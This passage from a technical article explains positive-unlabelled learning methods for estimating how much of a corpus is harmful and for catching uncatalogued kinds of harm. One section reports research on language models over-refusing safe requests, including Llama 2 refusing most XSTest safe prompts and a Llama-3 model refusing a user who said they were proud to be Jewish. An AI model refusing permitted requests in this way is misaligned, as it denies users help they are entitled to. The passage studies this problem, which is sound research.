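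Zhu and colleagues raise a more general objection. The proof assumes that the developer moves documents out of G, but a developer can't see G and has to copy documents from the whole corpus. They show that an idealised version of the practical method returns too low a value even when irreducibility holds.

Zhu and colleagues' own method also uses s, the highest probability that any document in a group is harmful. Within any group that contains labelled harm, the prior equals s times the smallest ratio. In the case where the maximum was 2.58%, a document that looks like labelled harm has a 62% chance of being harmful, so s is 0.62 and 0.62 × 2.58% recovers the prior of 1.6%. A developer could estimate s by investigating some of the documents that look like labelled harm, for instance by reading the rest of the conversation. To use this with existing estimators, Zhu and colleagues randomly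 discard some of the unlabelled items, run the estimator on the rest and multiply the result by the share they kept.

They tested it on ten problems in which irreducibility failed, with true shares between 10% and 75%. DEDPUL, an estimator based on the distribution of classifier scores, had an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their correction reduced this to 2.2 points, while regrouping raised it to 9.0. The comparison favours their method because it had extra information that regrouping lacked, but most developers could easily investigate a few hundred suspicious documents to get that information.

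Wrong labels can also raise an estimate. If 10% of the catalogue is acceptable text that annotators marked as harmful, the clearly harmful groups hold a smaller share of the catalogue, and the estimate rises from 1.6% to 1.78%. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) shows how to correct for this by also estimating the reverse quantity, the largest share of the catalogue that could have the same distribution as the corpus. Together, the two maximums determine both the prior and the share of wrong labels, provided that neither class is a mixture containing the other.

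### Best-bin estimation

Nobody can check every possible group of documents for the smallest ratio. Jain and colleagues prove that it's enough to use one score per document, from a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled documents. The scores needn't be accurate probabilities as long as they rank the documents correctly.

*Best-bin estimation*, which Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, builds on the same idea and asks less of the classifier. It only has to give its highest scores to a group that is almost entirely harmful. The procedure is short:

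1. Set aside part of the catalogue and part of the corpus, and train a classifier on the rest to separate labelled from unlabelled documents.
2. Score the documents that were set aside.
3. For each threshold, divide the share of the corpus that scores above it by the share of labelled harm that does.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest ratio after adding an allowance for sampling error, and return the plain ratio at that threshold.

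Three thresholds for the example might look like this:

| Threshold | Labelled harm above it | Corpus above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2.50% | 2.6% |
| Middle | 60% | 0.96% | 1.6% |
| High | 5% | 0.08% | 1.6% |

Many acceptable documents score above the low threshold, which raises the ratio, but none score above the other two. The estimate at the high threshold is unreliable because it depends on very few labelled examples. If the developer set aside a fifth of the catalogue, or 320 examples, about 16 would score above that threshold. By chance the number could easily be 12 or 20, which would change the estimate to 2.1% or 1.3%.

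The allowance in step 4 is meant to steer the method away from such thresholds. For a threshold that captures a share q of the labelled harm, Garg and colleagues add

(1.01 / q) × (√(ln(4/δ) / 2n_u) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2n_p)),

where n_u and n_p are the numbers of corpus documents and labelled examples set aside, and δ is the chance of error the developer accepts.

This formula works poorly when harm is rare. With 320 labelled examples, 200,000 documents and δ at 0.1, the allowance is 13 percentage points at the middle threshold and 8 at the low one. These allowances are much larger than the ratios, so the method chooses the low threshold and returns 2.6%. The developer would have to set aside about 10,000 labelled examples for the method to choose the middle one. A lemma in the same paper justifies a much smaller allowance when the ratio is small, about 0.7 points at the middle threshold. With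 that allowance, the method would return 1.6%.

Even a few acceptable documents above the threshold noticeably raise the estimate. If 0.1% of the rest of the corpus scored above the middle threshold, the estimate would rise by 0.16 points, a tenth of the true value.

Garg and colleagues also describe a method called TED, which alternates between estimating the prior and training the classifier. After each estimate, it removes that share of the unlabelled items, starting with those that look most like the labelled class, and trains the classifier for another round on what is left. Removing likely positives keeps the classifier from memorising them as negatives. The table gives the average errors of three methods, in percentage points, when the true share was 50%.

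| Task | Elkan and Noto | Best-bin | TED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative film reviews | 12.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0–4 and digits 5–9 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Two groups of CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.2 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 22.6 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The figures for the first two methods make them look better than they should, because Garg and colleagues used the true labels to decide when to stop training them, but didn't do so for TED. The result on film reviews, the only text in the table, is encouraging. But an error of 0.8 percentage points would be half of a prior of 1.6%, and we can't infer from errors at a true share of 50% how large they would be at 2%.

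Best-bin estimation is still in use, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026). Other recent work, such as *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026), assumes that the prior is known and suggests estimating it with older methods when it isn't.

### What the estimates leave out

All these methods estimate how much of the corpus resembles the catalogue. In the example, documents of kind A make up 1.0% of the corpus and 62.5% of the catalogue, a ratio of 1.6%. Kind B makes up 0.6% of the corpus and 37.5% of the catalogue, the same ratio. Kind C makes up 0.4% of the corpus and none of the catalogue, so it has no ratio and can't affect the minimum. With more data, a good estimator approaches 1.6%, although 2% of the corpus is harmful.

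The estimator can also miss some of the catalogued harm. Suppose 75% of the catalogue is A and 25% is B, perhaps because annotators find A easier to recognise. The ratio for A is now 1.0% divided by 75%, or 1.33%, and the ratio for B is 0.6% divided by 25%, or 2.4%. The estimator returns the smaller ratio, 1.33%, so it misses a sixth of the harm from A and B as well as all of C.

In general, if harm is irreducible, the estimate equals the true prior divided by the largest value of e(x)/c. This value is 1.25 for the original catalogue and 1.5 for the one with too much A. It can't be less than 1, so uneven labelling never raises the estimate, and the kind of harm that annotators label most thoroughly determines how far the estimate falls.

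A worse classifier can give a more accurate estimate. If the classifier gave all three kinds the same high score, a threshold just below that score would capture all the labelled harm and 2% of the corpus, which is the correct estimate. As the classifier learns to separate C from A and B, the estimate falls to 1.6%.

Overlap with acceptable text has the opposite effect. If about 0.4% of the rest of the corpus had the same distribution as the catalogue, the estimate would be 2%, the true share of harm. A developer who somehow learned that 2% was right might conclude that the catalogue was complete, when two errors had cancelled each other out.

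### Random audits

An audit avoids these problems because it doesn't use the catalogue. It needs no assumption about irreducibility or about how annotators chose the labelled examples. The developer draws documents at random, and people read them. If they read 5,000 documents from the example corpus, they should find about 100 harmful ones, including roughly 20 of kind C. The audit therefore estimates the full prior of 2%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

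Just detecting C takes fewer documents. Suppose that a filter has removed all of A and B, leaving 984,000 documents, of which 4,000 are of kind C. If r is the share of C, the chance that n random documents include none is

(1 − r)ⁿ, which is about e^(−rn) when r is small.

With r at 4,000/984,000, this falls to 5% when n is about 740, so reading 740 documents gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one of kind C. Without the filter it would take about 750 documents, so removing catalogued harm barely helps an audit beyond giving the auditors fewer familiar cases to read.

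One example of C shows that the category exists, but is not enough to estimate its share. To estimate that share with a standard error of a quarter of its true value, the auditors would need to find about 16 examples, which would mean checking about 3,900 documents.

The number of documents people must read grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. A harm that occurs once in a million documents requires about three million documents for the same 95% chance, far more than people could read for most purposes. Such a harm could still matter a great deal if a single instance is dangerous or if a system handles billions of messages.

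A developer can use the same formula to interpret an audit that finds nothing. If the true rate were 3/n, the chance of finding nothing in n documents would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After a clean audit of 300 documents, this limit is 1%, or up to 10,000 harmful documents in a corpus of a million. After a clean audit of 3,000, it is 0.1%, or up to 1,000 harmful documents.

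The limit holds only if the sample is random. Auditors may prefer to read documents that a filter scores as borderline, because they find more harm per hour that way. But if the filter gives C the same low scores as ordinary text, this sample could contain none of it, and the 3/n limit would not apply to the corpus as a whole.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

An audit will probably miss some kinds of harm entirely. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, measures how much of the harm belongs to kinds that haven't turned up yet. If an audit finds n harmful documents, and n₁ kinds of harm appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next harmful document is of a new kind is approximately

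n₁ / n.

Suppose auditors read 2,500 documents and find 50 harmful ones: 20 phishing messages, 14 pieces of hate speech, 8 that encourage self-harm, 4 forged invoices and 4 others, each of a different kind. Four kinds appear only once, so we estimate that 4/50, or 8%, of harmful documents belong to kinds the auditors haven't seen. If 2% of a million documents are harmful, that is about 1,600 documents.

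This works because each of the 50 documents can be treated as if it had arrived last. For 46 of them, the other 49 include a document of the same kind. The remaining 4 are the only ones of their kind, so a last arrival picked at random from the 50 would have been of a new kind 8% of the time.

The estimate is rough because it uses only 50 harmful documents, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. It also depends on how finely the auditors divide the kinds. If they put the four single documents together under "other", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero. The estimate also measures the share of harm in unseen kinds but not how many there are, so 8% could mean one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones.

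A developer can't apply the formula to the catalogue instead, because a catalogue isn't a random sample of harm. No kind appears exactly once in the example catalogue, so the formula would estimate the unseen share as zero, even though the catalogue misses kind C. The formula is likely to underestimate the unseen share for real catalogues too, since developers usually collect many examples of each category they list.

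### Whether the auditor recognises the harm

These calculations all assume that auditors can recognise harm. If they work from the list of categories behind the catalogue, they may read a document of kind C, find that no category fits and mark it as acceptable. The auditors then find no harm, and the 3/n limit applies only to harm they would have recognised.

Auditors must read more documents if they recognise only some of those of kind C. If they recognise a share q of the ones they read, the limit becomes 3/(qn). When q is 50%, they need to read about 1,470 documents instead of 740 for a 95% chance of noticing C. If q is zero, they won't notice C however many documents they read.

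More reading wouldn't necessarily have helped OpenAI with the GPT-4o update, which it released despite some testers' unease. An audit is more likely to catch harm the labels miss if auditors can report that something seems wrong without naming a category, and if somebody follows up on those reports. A developer can estimate q by planting harmful documents among those auditors read, but only for kinds of harm somebody has already thought of.

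## When labelled examples cover only part of a class

PU learning doesn't use labelled acceptable text, but many developers have some. They can train an ordinary classifier on examples of both classes, which works well if the examples represent both classes fairly. But often one class is so varied that its examples cover only part of it. Researchers call such examples *biased negatives* because they usually call the more varied class negative.

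Either harmful or acceptable use can be the more varied class. If new kinds of harm keep appearing, the catalogue of known harms is the biased sample, and a classifier may let through a kind of harm missing from its training examples. If the harm is well known but people use the system for many purposes, the examples of acceptable use are the biased sample, and the usual result is false alarms. "Negative" refers to the class with the biased sample, so it means harmful in the first case and acceptable in the second.

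In the example with three kinds of harm, suppose the developer trains a classifier on labelled acceptable documents and the catalogue. No document of kind C appears in training, so the classifier fits the data equally well whether it flags C or passes it. This is an improvement on the PU risk, which counted every flagged document of kind C as a false alarm. But the classifier may still pass C. Many simple text classifiers add up the evidence from individual words. If A and B contain words such as "password" and "refund" and C doesn't, nothing in C counts as evidence of harm, and the classifier will probably pass it.

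The developer would also lose the improvement if they removed A and B from the corpus and labelled the rest acceptable, because the rest includes C.

### False alarms from unrepresentative safe examples

A language model *over-refuses* when it declines a request it could have answered safely. A biased sample of acceptable requests could cause this. Suppose 300 harmful prompts in a training set contain the word "kill", but only 3 acceptable ones do. A classifier that learns these proportions gives any prompt with that word a 99% chance of being harmful, even if most people who type it are asking about software or games.

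*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this behaviour with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, although its reply mentioned that the question might be about a game.

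Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words. This fits the explanation from biased examples, but training data can't be the only cause, because refusals also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the time with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Adding a safety prompt to a model from the company Mistral raised full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%.

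Collecting more ordinary safe prompts probably wouldn't help much. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that random prompts from standard datasets rarely trigger refusals, because the prompts that do are close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Even an unbiased sample of safe prompts can therefore contain too few of these to show a model where the boundary is. To get enough of them, the researchers had a language model write harmful prompts and reword each one into five harmless ones. They kept the 80,000 that a majority of three other models judged safe. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of these and Claude 2.1 refused 73%, though newer models usually refused fewer than their predecessors.

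Over-refusal may be an unavoidable result of making models safer, but the evidence is mixed. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on a harder subset of about 1,000 safe prompts and found that models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more of these safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). But in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 models with downloadable weights.

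Much of the difference probably comes from what each paper measured. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both safe and harmful prompts, so a model that tends to refuse everything scores high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas instead checked whether the model's answer was harmful, so a harmless answer to a harmful prompt counted as safe. Two of their models show that the amount of over-refusal needed to avoid harm isn't fixed. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of safe prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while the corresponding figures for Airavata-7B were 40.7% and 11.7%. All of these models are fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

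In an example unrelated to violence or crime, Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. A related model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one test. A likely reason is that words for this group appear more often in the hateful examples used for safety training than in the harmless ones, but the study didn't examine the training data.

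Adding correctly labelled borderline safe prompts to the training set may not stop a model from refusing harmless requests, according to Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They examined the *gradients*, the changes to a model's parameters that each training example would produce. Harmful examples all produced similar changes, which therefore added up. These changes were more like those that would teach the model to refuse a borderline safe prompt than those that would teach it to answer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can therefore partly undo its training to answer harmless ones.

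Their remedy removes the components of the borderline examples' gradients that lie along the main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. It reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more than the next best method, in relative terms, without making the models less safe. This is modest support for the explanation, because the remedy has two parts and the published gradient analysis comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Still, better coverage of acceptable requests may not be enough.

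Guard models can also over-refuse because they judge the request rather than the response. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) added several guard models to LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles images and text, and tested them on XSTest prompts with matching images. Refusals rose substantially. Li and Zhan argue that this was mainly because the guard models judged only the request, and so blocked requests that LLaVA would have handled safely. A perfectly representative set of safe prompts wouldn't fix that.

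### Discarding the biased examples or keeping them

Spam filters have a similar problem. Li, Liu and Ng (2010), in *Negative Training Data can be Harmful to Text Classification*, point out that a filter trained on a university's email may do badly at a company, because the two receive similar spam but different legitimate email. They suggest discarding the university's legitimate email and using PU learning on its labelled spam and the company's unlabelled email.

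Li and colleagues tested the idea on news articles from Reuters and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The task was to find documents on one topic, using labelled negatives from only one or two others. As they added more documents on new topics to the test set, the F1 scores of ordinary classifiers fell further. The best PU methods lost much less on Reuters and almost nothing on 20 Newsgroups. When the test set contained no new topics, the labelled negatives made little difference. With one negative topic from Reuters, an ordinary classifier scored 0.971 and their PU method 0.960.

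The PU methods had an important advantage because they used the test set as their unlabelled data, so their training included documents about the new topics. A developer whose unlabelled data predates a new use of the system wouldn't have this advantage.

A developer worried about new kinds of harm could do the equivalent by discarding the catalogue and training on labelled acceptable text and the unlabelled corpus. Anything in the corpus that doesn't look acceptable would then count as harm, including kind C. But this ignores everything the developer knows about A and B, and Li and colleagues end by suggesting that labelled negatives might still be useful when combined with unlabelled data.

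Fei and Liu (2015), in *Social Media Text Classification under Negative Covariate Shift*, keep the labelled negatives but change how the classifier represents documents. An ordinary classifier draws a line between the wanted topic and the labelled negatives, and documents on a new topic can fall on either side. Fei and Liu compute the centre of the wanted topic and describe each document by 15 measures of its similarity to that centre. The classifier then learns how close a document must be to count as on topic, in effect drawing a circle around the topic. A document on a new topic is likely to fall outside the circle, whichever direction it lies in.

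The experiments used Amazon reviews of 50 types of product. Each type was the wanted topic in turn, and the training set included negatives from 10 of the other 49. The table shows average results.

| Negatives in the test set | Ordinary classifier, F1 | Similarity to centre, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 topics seen in training | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| The 39 other topics | 0.282 | 0.491 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the drop because the test on new topics had almost four times as many negatives, which created more chances for false alarms. The average precision and recall imply that the ordinary classifier wrongly accepted roughly 4% of reviews on negative topics it had seen and 10% on new ones. With the similarity measures, the figures were about 2% and 3%. Covering more negative topics in training also helped. With 40 of them, the ordinary classifier wrongly accepted only about 4% of reviews on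 new topics, although its recall on the wanted topic fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

This approach suits a narrow, well-defined class, such as reviews of lamps. To catch new kinds of harm, a developer would have to draw the circle around all acceptable text. That text includes recipes, tax advice and computer code, and it has no obvious centre. A circle large enough to contain it would probably include much of the harmful text too.

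### Training on acceptable, catalogued and unlabelled text

In *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2019) combine all three kinds of data. Their method can treat harm as the varied class, with labelled acceptable text as the positive data, the catalogue as the biased negative data and the corpus as the unlabelled data.

Write a for the share of the corpus that is acceptable and h for the share that belongs to catalogued kinds of harm. With flag and pass again standing for the average losses, the risk splits into three parts:

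R = a × flag(acceptable) + h × pass(A, B) + (1 − a − h) × pass(everything else).

In the example, a is 0.98, h is 0.016 and "everything else" is kind C, with a share of 0.004. The last term is therefore 0.004 × pass(C) instead of the PU risk's 0.004 × flag(C), so training now correctly penalises the filter for passing C.

The developer can calculate the first two parts from labelled examples but has no examples of C for the third. Hsieh and colleagues get around this with σ(x), the probability that a document with features x is of a covered kind, meaning acceptable or catalogued. The third part equals the average over the whole corpus of

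(1 − σ(x)) × the loss for passing x.

Each unlabelled document thus counts as harm with a weight of 1 − σ(x), the probability that neither set of labelled examples covers it. With correct values of σ, the weights in the example are:

| Unlabelled documents | σ(x) | Weight as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1 | 0 |
| Kinds A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Kind C | 0 | 1 |

A and B get no weight here because the catalogue already represents them in the second part. In practice, σ is an estimate. If the estimate for C were 0.05, each document of kind C would count as 95% of a harmful example, even though nobody had labelled any.

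Training takes two steps:

1. Combine the labelled acceptable documents and the catalogue into a single labelled class, and train a classifier to separate it from the rest of the corpus, using the non-negative PU risk. This classifier's output is the estimate of σ(x).
2. Train the final classifier on all three sets of data, with unlabelled documents weighted as above.

The full method adds a refinement to the second step. Hsieh and colleagues noticed that a flexible network eventually classifies even an unlabelled document with a small weight as negative. They therefore set a cut-off, η, and use only the unlabelled documents whose σ(x) is at or below it. Above the cut-off, they estimate the same quantity from labelled documents, each with an extra weight of

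(1 − σ(x)) / σ(x)

as harm. This is close to zero for a document that is clearly of a covered kind. They set η so that the number of unlabelled documents in use is a fixed fraction, such as 0.9, of the number that should belong to "everything else". In the example corpus, this would be the 3,600 documents that look least like anything labelled.

### How much the biased examples help

Hsieh and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that treats the labelled negatives as a fair sample. The table gives the share of test items each method misclassified, averaged over ten runs. In the 20 Newsgroups task, the negative class consisted of groups on science, society and debate. In the CIFAR-10 photograph task, it was everything except four kinds of mammal.

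| Task | Labelled negatives | Standard method | Hsieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | None | 14.67% | 13.30% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Science only | 14.69% | 13.10% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Debate only | 14.38% | 12.61% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Uneven mix of all three | 14.41% | 12.18% |
| Mammals | None | 23.78% | 21.13% |
| Mammals | Birds and frogs | 22.00% | 18.83% |
| Mammals | Cars and trucks | 22.00% | 20.19% |

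The science posts did not improve the standard method and barely improved the new one. The new method had most of its lead in that row without any labelled negatives, and the further gain of 0.2 percentage points is well within the variation between runs. Other biased samples helped more. Birds and frogs reduced the error by 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 for cars and trucks. Hsieh and colleagues explain that birds and frogs look more like mammals and are therefore harder to classify without labels. For a developer with limited time to label harm, this suggests starting with the kinds that most resemble acceptable text.

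The unlabelled data helped a lot when the labelled negatives left out whole topics. In another test on 20 Newsgroups, ordinary classifiers trained on positives, with only science posts as negatives, misclassified 25.3% of the test posts when given 400 science posts and 19.7% when given 1,000. The new method, trained on 1,600 items in total, some of them unlabelled, misclassified 13.1%. When the labelled negatives were an uneven mix of all the topics, an ordinary classifier with 1,000 of them did as well as the new method (13.7% against 14.0%). So the unlabelled data made up for missing topics, but it didn't noticeably help when only the proportions were wrong, because that did little damage.

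The same test included Fei and Liu's similarity measures. With 400 science posts, they reduced the ordinary classifier's error from 25.3% to 21.2%, but with 1,000 posts from the mix, they raised it from 13.7% to 17.4%. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the positive class had no meaningful centre because it covered several subjects. Acceptable text also covers many subjects, so it would have the same problem.

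A developer may have no unlabelled data, for example before launching a product. Watanabe and Matsui (2022), in *Classification from Positive and Biased Negative Data with Skewed Labeled Posterior Probability*, adapt the method to this case. They tested it on artificial data with four groups of negatives, only one of which appeared in training. When the training group was the one furthest from the positives, their method classified 95.4% of test points correctly, compared with 87.1% for an ordinary classifier. When it was the nearest group, the ordinary classifier reached 96.1% without any correction, which is another reason to label the harm closest to acceptable text. But all four groups lay in the same direction from the positives, so a boundary placed correctly for one group worked for the others. Without unlabelled data, a classifier would have no evidence that kind C lay in a different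 direction.

### When the missing category is rare

The method of Hsieh and colleagues gives C the right weight in principle, but their tests were much easier than the example. When they trained on the handwritten digits 1, 3 and 5 as biased negatives, the uncovered digits, 7 and 9, made up 21% of the data. In their other tests with whole categories missing, the uncovered categories made up 23% to 40%. In the example, C makes up 0.4% of the corpus, so a sample of 6,000 unlabelled documents, as many as the unlabelled digits they used, would contain about 24 from C.

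The developer also needs to know a and h, because C's share is found by subtracting both from 1. If the developer estimates a at 97.5% instead of 98%, C's share more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.9%. If they estimate it at 98.5%, C's share is −0.1%, which is impossible. Hsieh and colleagues tried values of h that were 20% too high or too low, and the results were rarely noticeably worse. But for the digits, an error of that size changes the uncovered share from 21% to 15% or 27%, while in the example it changes the share from 0.4% to 0.08% or 0.72%.

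Estimating a to within a tenth of a percentage point is hard. The best result on text that Garg and colleagues reported for their prior estimators was off by 0.8 points, twice the share of C. A random audit might do better, but if the auditors mark C as acceptable, they will estimate a at 98.4%, the remainder will be zero, and the risk will not include C. If they recognise C, the examples they find can be added directly to the catalogue.

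The method also assumes that the labelled acceptable documents are a fair sample of all acceptable text. Even if they are, a small sample will miss rare kinds. A harmless kind of text that makes up 0.2% of acceptable documents, or about 2,000 in the corpus, has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 500. Its documents then look as unfamiliar as C and get the same weight as harm. If there are ten such kinds, we should expect the sample to miss three or four, which together contain about 7,200 documents. The filter would learn to flag some of these along with C, so trying to catch unseen harm would cause the same false alarms as an unrepresentative safe set.

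A person can tell the two apart more easily than the filter can. If those 7,200 harmless documents and the 4,000 of kind C are the ones that look least like anything labelled, a person reading a random sample of them will find that about one in three is of kind C, compared with one in 250 in the whole corpus.

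## Finding a new kind of harm in unlabelled deployment data

A developer who knows how far a catalogue over-represents some kinds of harm can correct for it, but the correction doesn't help with a kind of harm that nobody labelled. To find that kind, the developer can use unlabelled requests and responses collected after deployment. If a kind of harm appears in this data but not in the training corpus, a classifier may be able to learn the difference between the two.

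### Correcting for uneven labelling

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, drop the SCAR assumption and let the chance of a label, e(x), vary from one harmful item to another. They call e(x) the item's *propensity score*. A labelled item with a score of 1 in 20 stands for 20 harmful items, 19 of which have no label and so count as acceptable in the training data. The correction gives each labelled item a weight of

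1/e(x) as harmful and 1 − 1/e(x) as acceptable.

The second weight is negative, which cancels out the effect of harmful items wrongly counted as acceptable. Each unlabelled item still counts as acceptable, with a weight of 1.

Suppose annotators had searched the example corpus and labelled one in 10 documents of kind A, one in 20 of kind B and none of kind C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
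| Labelled documents | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Weight of each as harmful | 10 | 20 | – |
| Total weight as harmful | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Total weight as acceptable | 9,000 − 9,000 = 0 | 5,700 − 5,700 = 0 | 4,000 |

Kind B made up only 23% of the labelled examples, but weighting raises this to 37.5%, its true share of the harm from A and B. Bekker and colleagues prove that the weighted risk is unbiased if the scores are right. In the proof, each labelled item's weight, 1/e(x), cancels its chance of being labelled, e(x). For kind C that chance is zero, so there are no labelled documents to weight. The weighted risk therefore counts all 4,000 documents of kind C as acceptable, as the PU risk did.

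A very small chance of a label isn't much better. If annotators labelled one in 2,000 documents of kind C, we would expect two labelled examples, each with a weight of 2,000. The estimated total is right on average, but there is a 14% chance of no labelled examples, and four would count as 8,000 documents when there are only 4,000.

Developers rarely know the propensity scores, and they can't tell from the data alone whether a document is unlabelled because it is acceptable or because its score is low. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the score depends on fewer features than the classifier uses. If it depended only on a document's language, for example, SCAR would hold within each language, and the developer could estimate the prior one language at a time. They also describe a method that alternates between training a classifier for harm and training a model of the scores. The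 assumption fails in any language where annotators labelled documents of kind A or B, because documents of kind C have a different chance of being labelled.

Underestimating a score causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. At a score of 5%, B's 300 labelled examples count as 6,000 documents. If the developer estimated the score at 2.5%, they would count as 12,000. With an estimate of 10%, they would count as 3,000.

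*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights and letting the class prior set the total. If every score is half its true value, the errors cancel. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, where one of four kinds of vehicle had 72% of the labels and another had 3%. The uneven labels lowered the accuracy of Dist-PU, an existing PU method, from 91.9% to 84.5%. The weights raised it to 87.0%, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy. They note that the benefit shrinks when some kinds have so few labels that their scores approach zero.

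### Assuming that acceptable text stays the same

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that a classifier can learn to catch new harm even when that harm has nothing in common with the labelled harm. The method needs two unlabelled collections besides the catalogue, one from the time of training and one from deployment, and it assumes that acceptable documents have the same distribution in both. Anything in the deployment data that the acceptable documents can't account for must then be harmful.

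The method has two steps:

1. Train a PU classifier on the catalogue and the training corpus. Weight each document in the corpus by its estimated probability of being acceptable. The weighted corpus now stands in for a labelled sample of acceptable text.
2. Train the final classifier on this stand-in sample and the unlabelled deployment data. This is PU learning with the roles reversed, because the labelled class is now the acceptable one.

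If a is the share of the deployment data that is acceptable, the second step minimises

R = |pass(deployment) − a × pass(acceptable)| + a × flag(acceptable),

where pass and flag are average losses, as before. The vertical bars make the first part positive, which limits overfitting in much the same way as the non-negative PU risk.

Suppose the training corpus dates from before kind C existed, while the deployment data has the same composition as the example corpus. Subtracting the acceptable 98% leaves

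0.016 × pass(A, B) + 0.004 × pass(C),

so training penalises the filter for passing C, although nobody has labelled a single example of it.

This works only because C is new. If C had already made up 0.4% of the training corpus, the first step would have counted it as acceptable, and the stand-in sample would contain it. The second step would then accept C unless its share had more than doubled. The method can therefore find a harm that is new or has grown sharply, but not one that has stayed at about the same level.

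Hammoudeh and Lowd assume the share of harm in each collection is known, but they also give a way to estimate it for deployment data. A wrong value can make a filter that misses the new harm look better than one that catches it. Suppose the developer assumes that harm still makes up 1.6% of deployment data, as it did before C appeared. If the loss counts mistakes, a filter that flags A and B but misses C has an estimated risk of zero, while a filter that flags all three has an estimated risk of 0.004.

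In one test on the 20 Newsgroups dataset, the labelled positives were posts about computing and atheism, while the positives in deployment were about society, politics and religion. The negatives were about recreation and items for sale. The best version of the method misclassified 5.6% of posts, compared with 35.3% for the non-negative PU method and 2.1% for a classifier trained on labelled deployment data.

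In a harder test on spam, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained on emails from 2005 and tested on emails from 2007. They used 500 labelled spam emails and 1,250 unlabelled emails from each year, and varied the share of spam in the training data.

| Method | Emails misclassified |
|---|---|
| Best version of the two-step method | 25.1–29.3% |
| Earlier method for shifting data | 34.6–38.5% |
| Non-negative PU learning | 40.5–41.1% |
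| Training on labelled 2007 emails | 0.6% |

Half of the 2007 emails were spam, so guessing would give an error of 50%. The non-negative method misclassified about 2% of emails from the same year as its training data, so the change in the emails caused nearly all of its errors on the 2007 emails. The two-step method removed a substantial part of those errors, but it still misclassified a quarter of the emails, which is too many for a spam filter to be useful in practice.

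A likely reason for the remaining errors is that the acceptable emails changed too. Most from 2005 came from Enron, an energy company, and many from 2007 came from a university. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose this test partly because it breaks their assumption, as real data often will.

They also state that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions if both classes can change freely. For example, suppose 4,000 documents of an unfamiliar kind appear in deployment. They could be a new scam or a harmless new use of the product. The unlabelled data would be identical in both cases, so any method that gets one case right will get the other wrong.

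### Letting familiar uses grow and shrink

Even an ordinary change in what people ask for can violate the assumption that the mix of acceptable text stays fixed. Suppose coding requests rise from 10% of acceptable text to 30% of all deployment data, while harm stays at 2%. The remaining 68% is other acceptable requests, which used to be 90% of acceptable text. A developer who estimated a from these figures would conclude that at most 68/90, or 76%, of the deployment data was acceptable. With that value, the two-step method would learn to flag every coding request.

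*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) allows for such changes. In *open-set label shift*, the known classes can change in size and one new class may appear, but the distribution of documents within each known class must stay the same. PU learning is the special case with a single known class. For safety data, the known classes could be the catalogued harms and several kinds of acceptable request, if the developer has labelled examples of each.

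The problem has a single solution only if some further condition holds. One sufficient condition is that each known class includes some documents that could not belong to any other class, including the new one. This extends the idea of an anchor set to several classes. Another sufficient condition is that the new class doesn't overlap with the known classes, as long as the known classes differ enough from each other for the data to determine their proportions.

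One could estimate the share of each known class separately and take whatever is left as the new class. But the estimates tend to be slightly too high, and the errors add up. With ten known classes, each overestimated by 0.1 percentage points, the remainder would be a full point too low, more than twice the share of C. PULSE, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, avoids this problem:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the known classes apart.
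2. Use best-bin estimation on its scores to estimate how common each known class is in deployment, and keep only the proportions between them.
3. Resample the training data to match those proportions.
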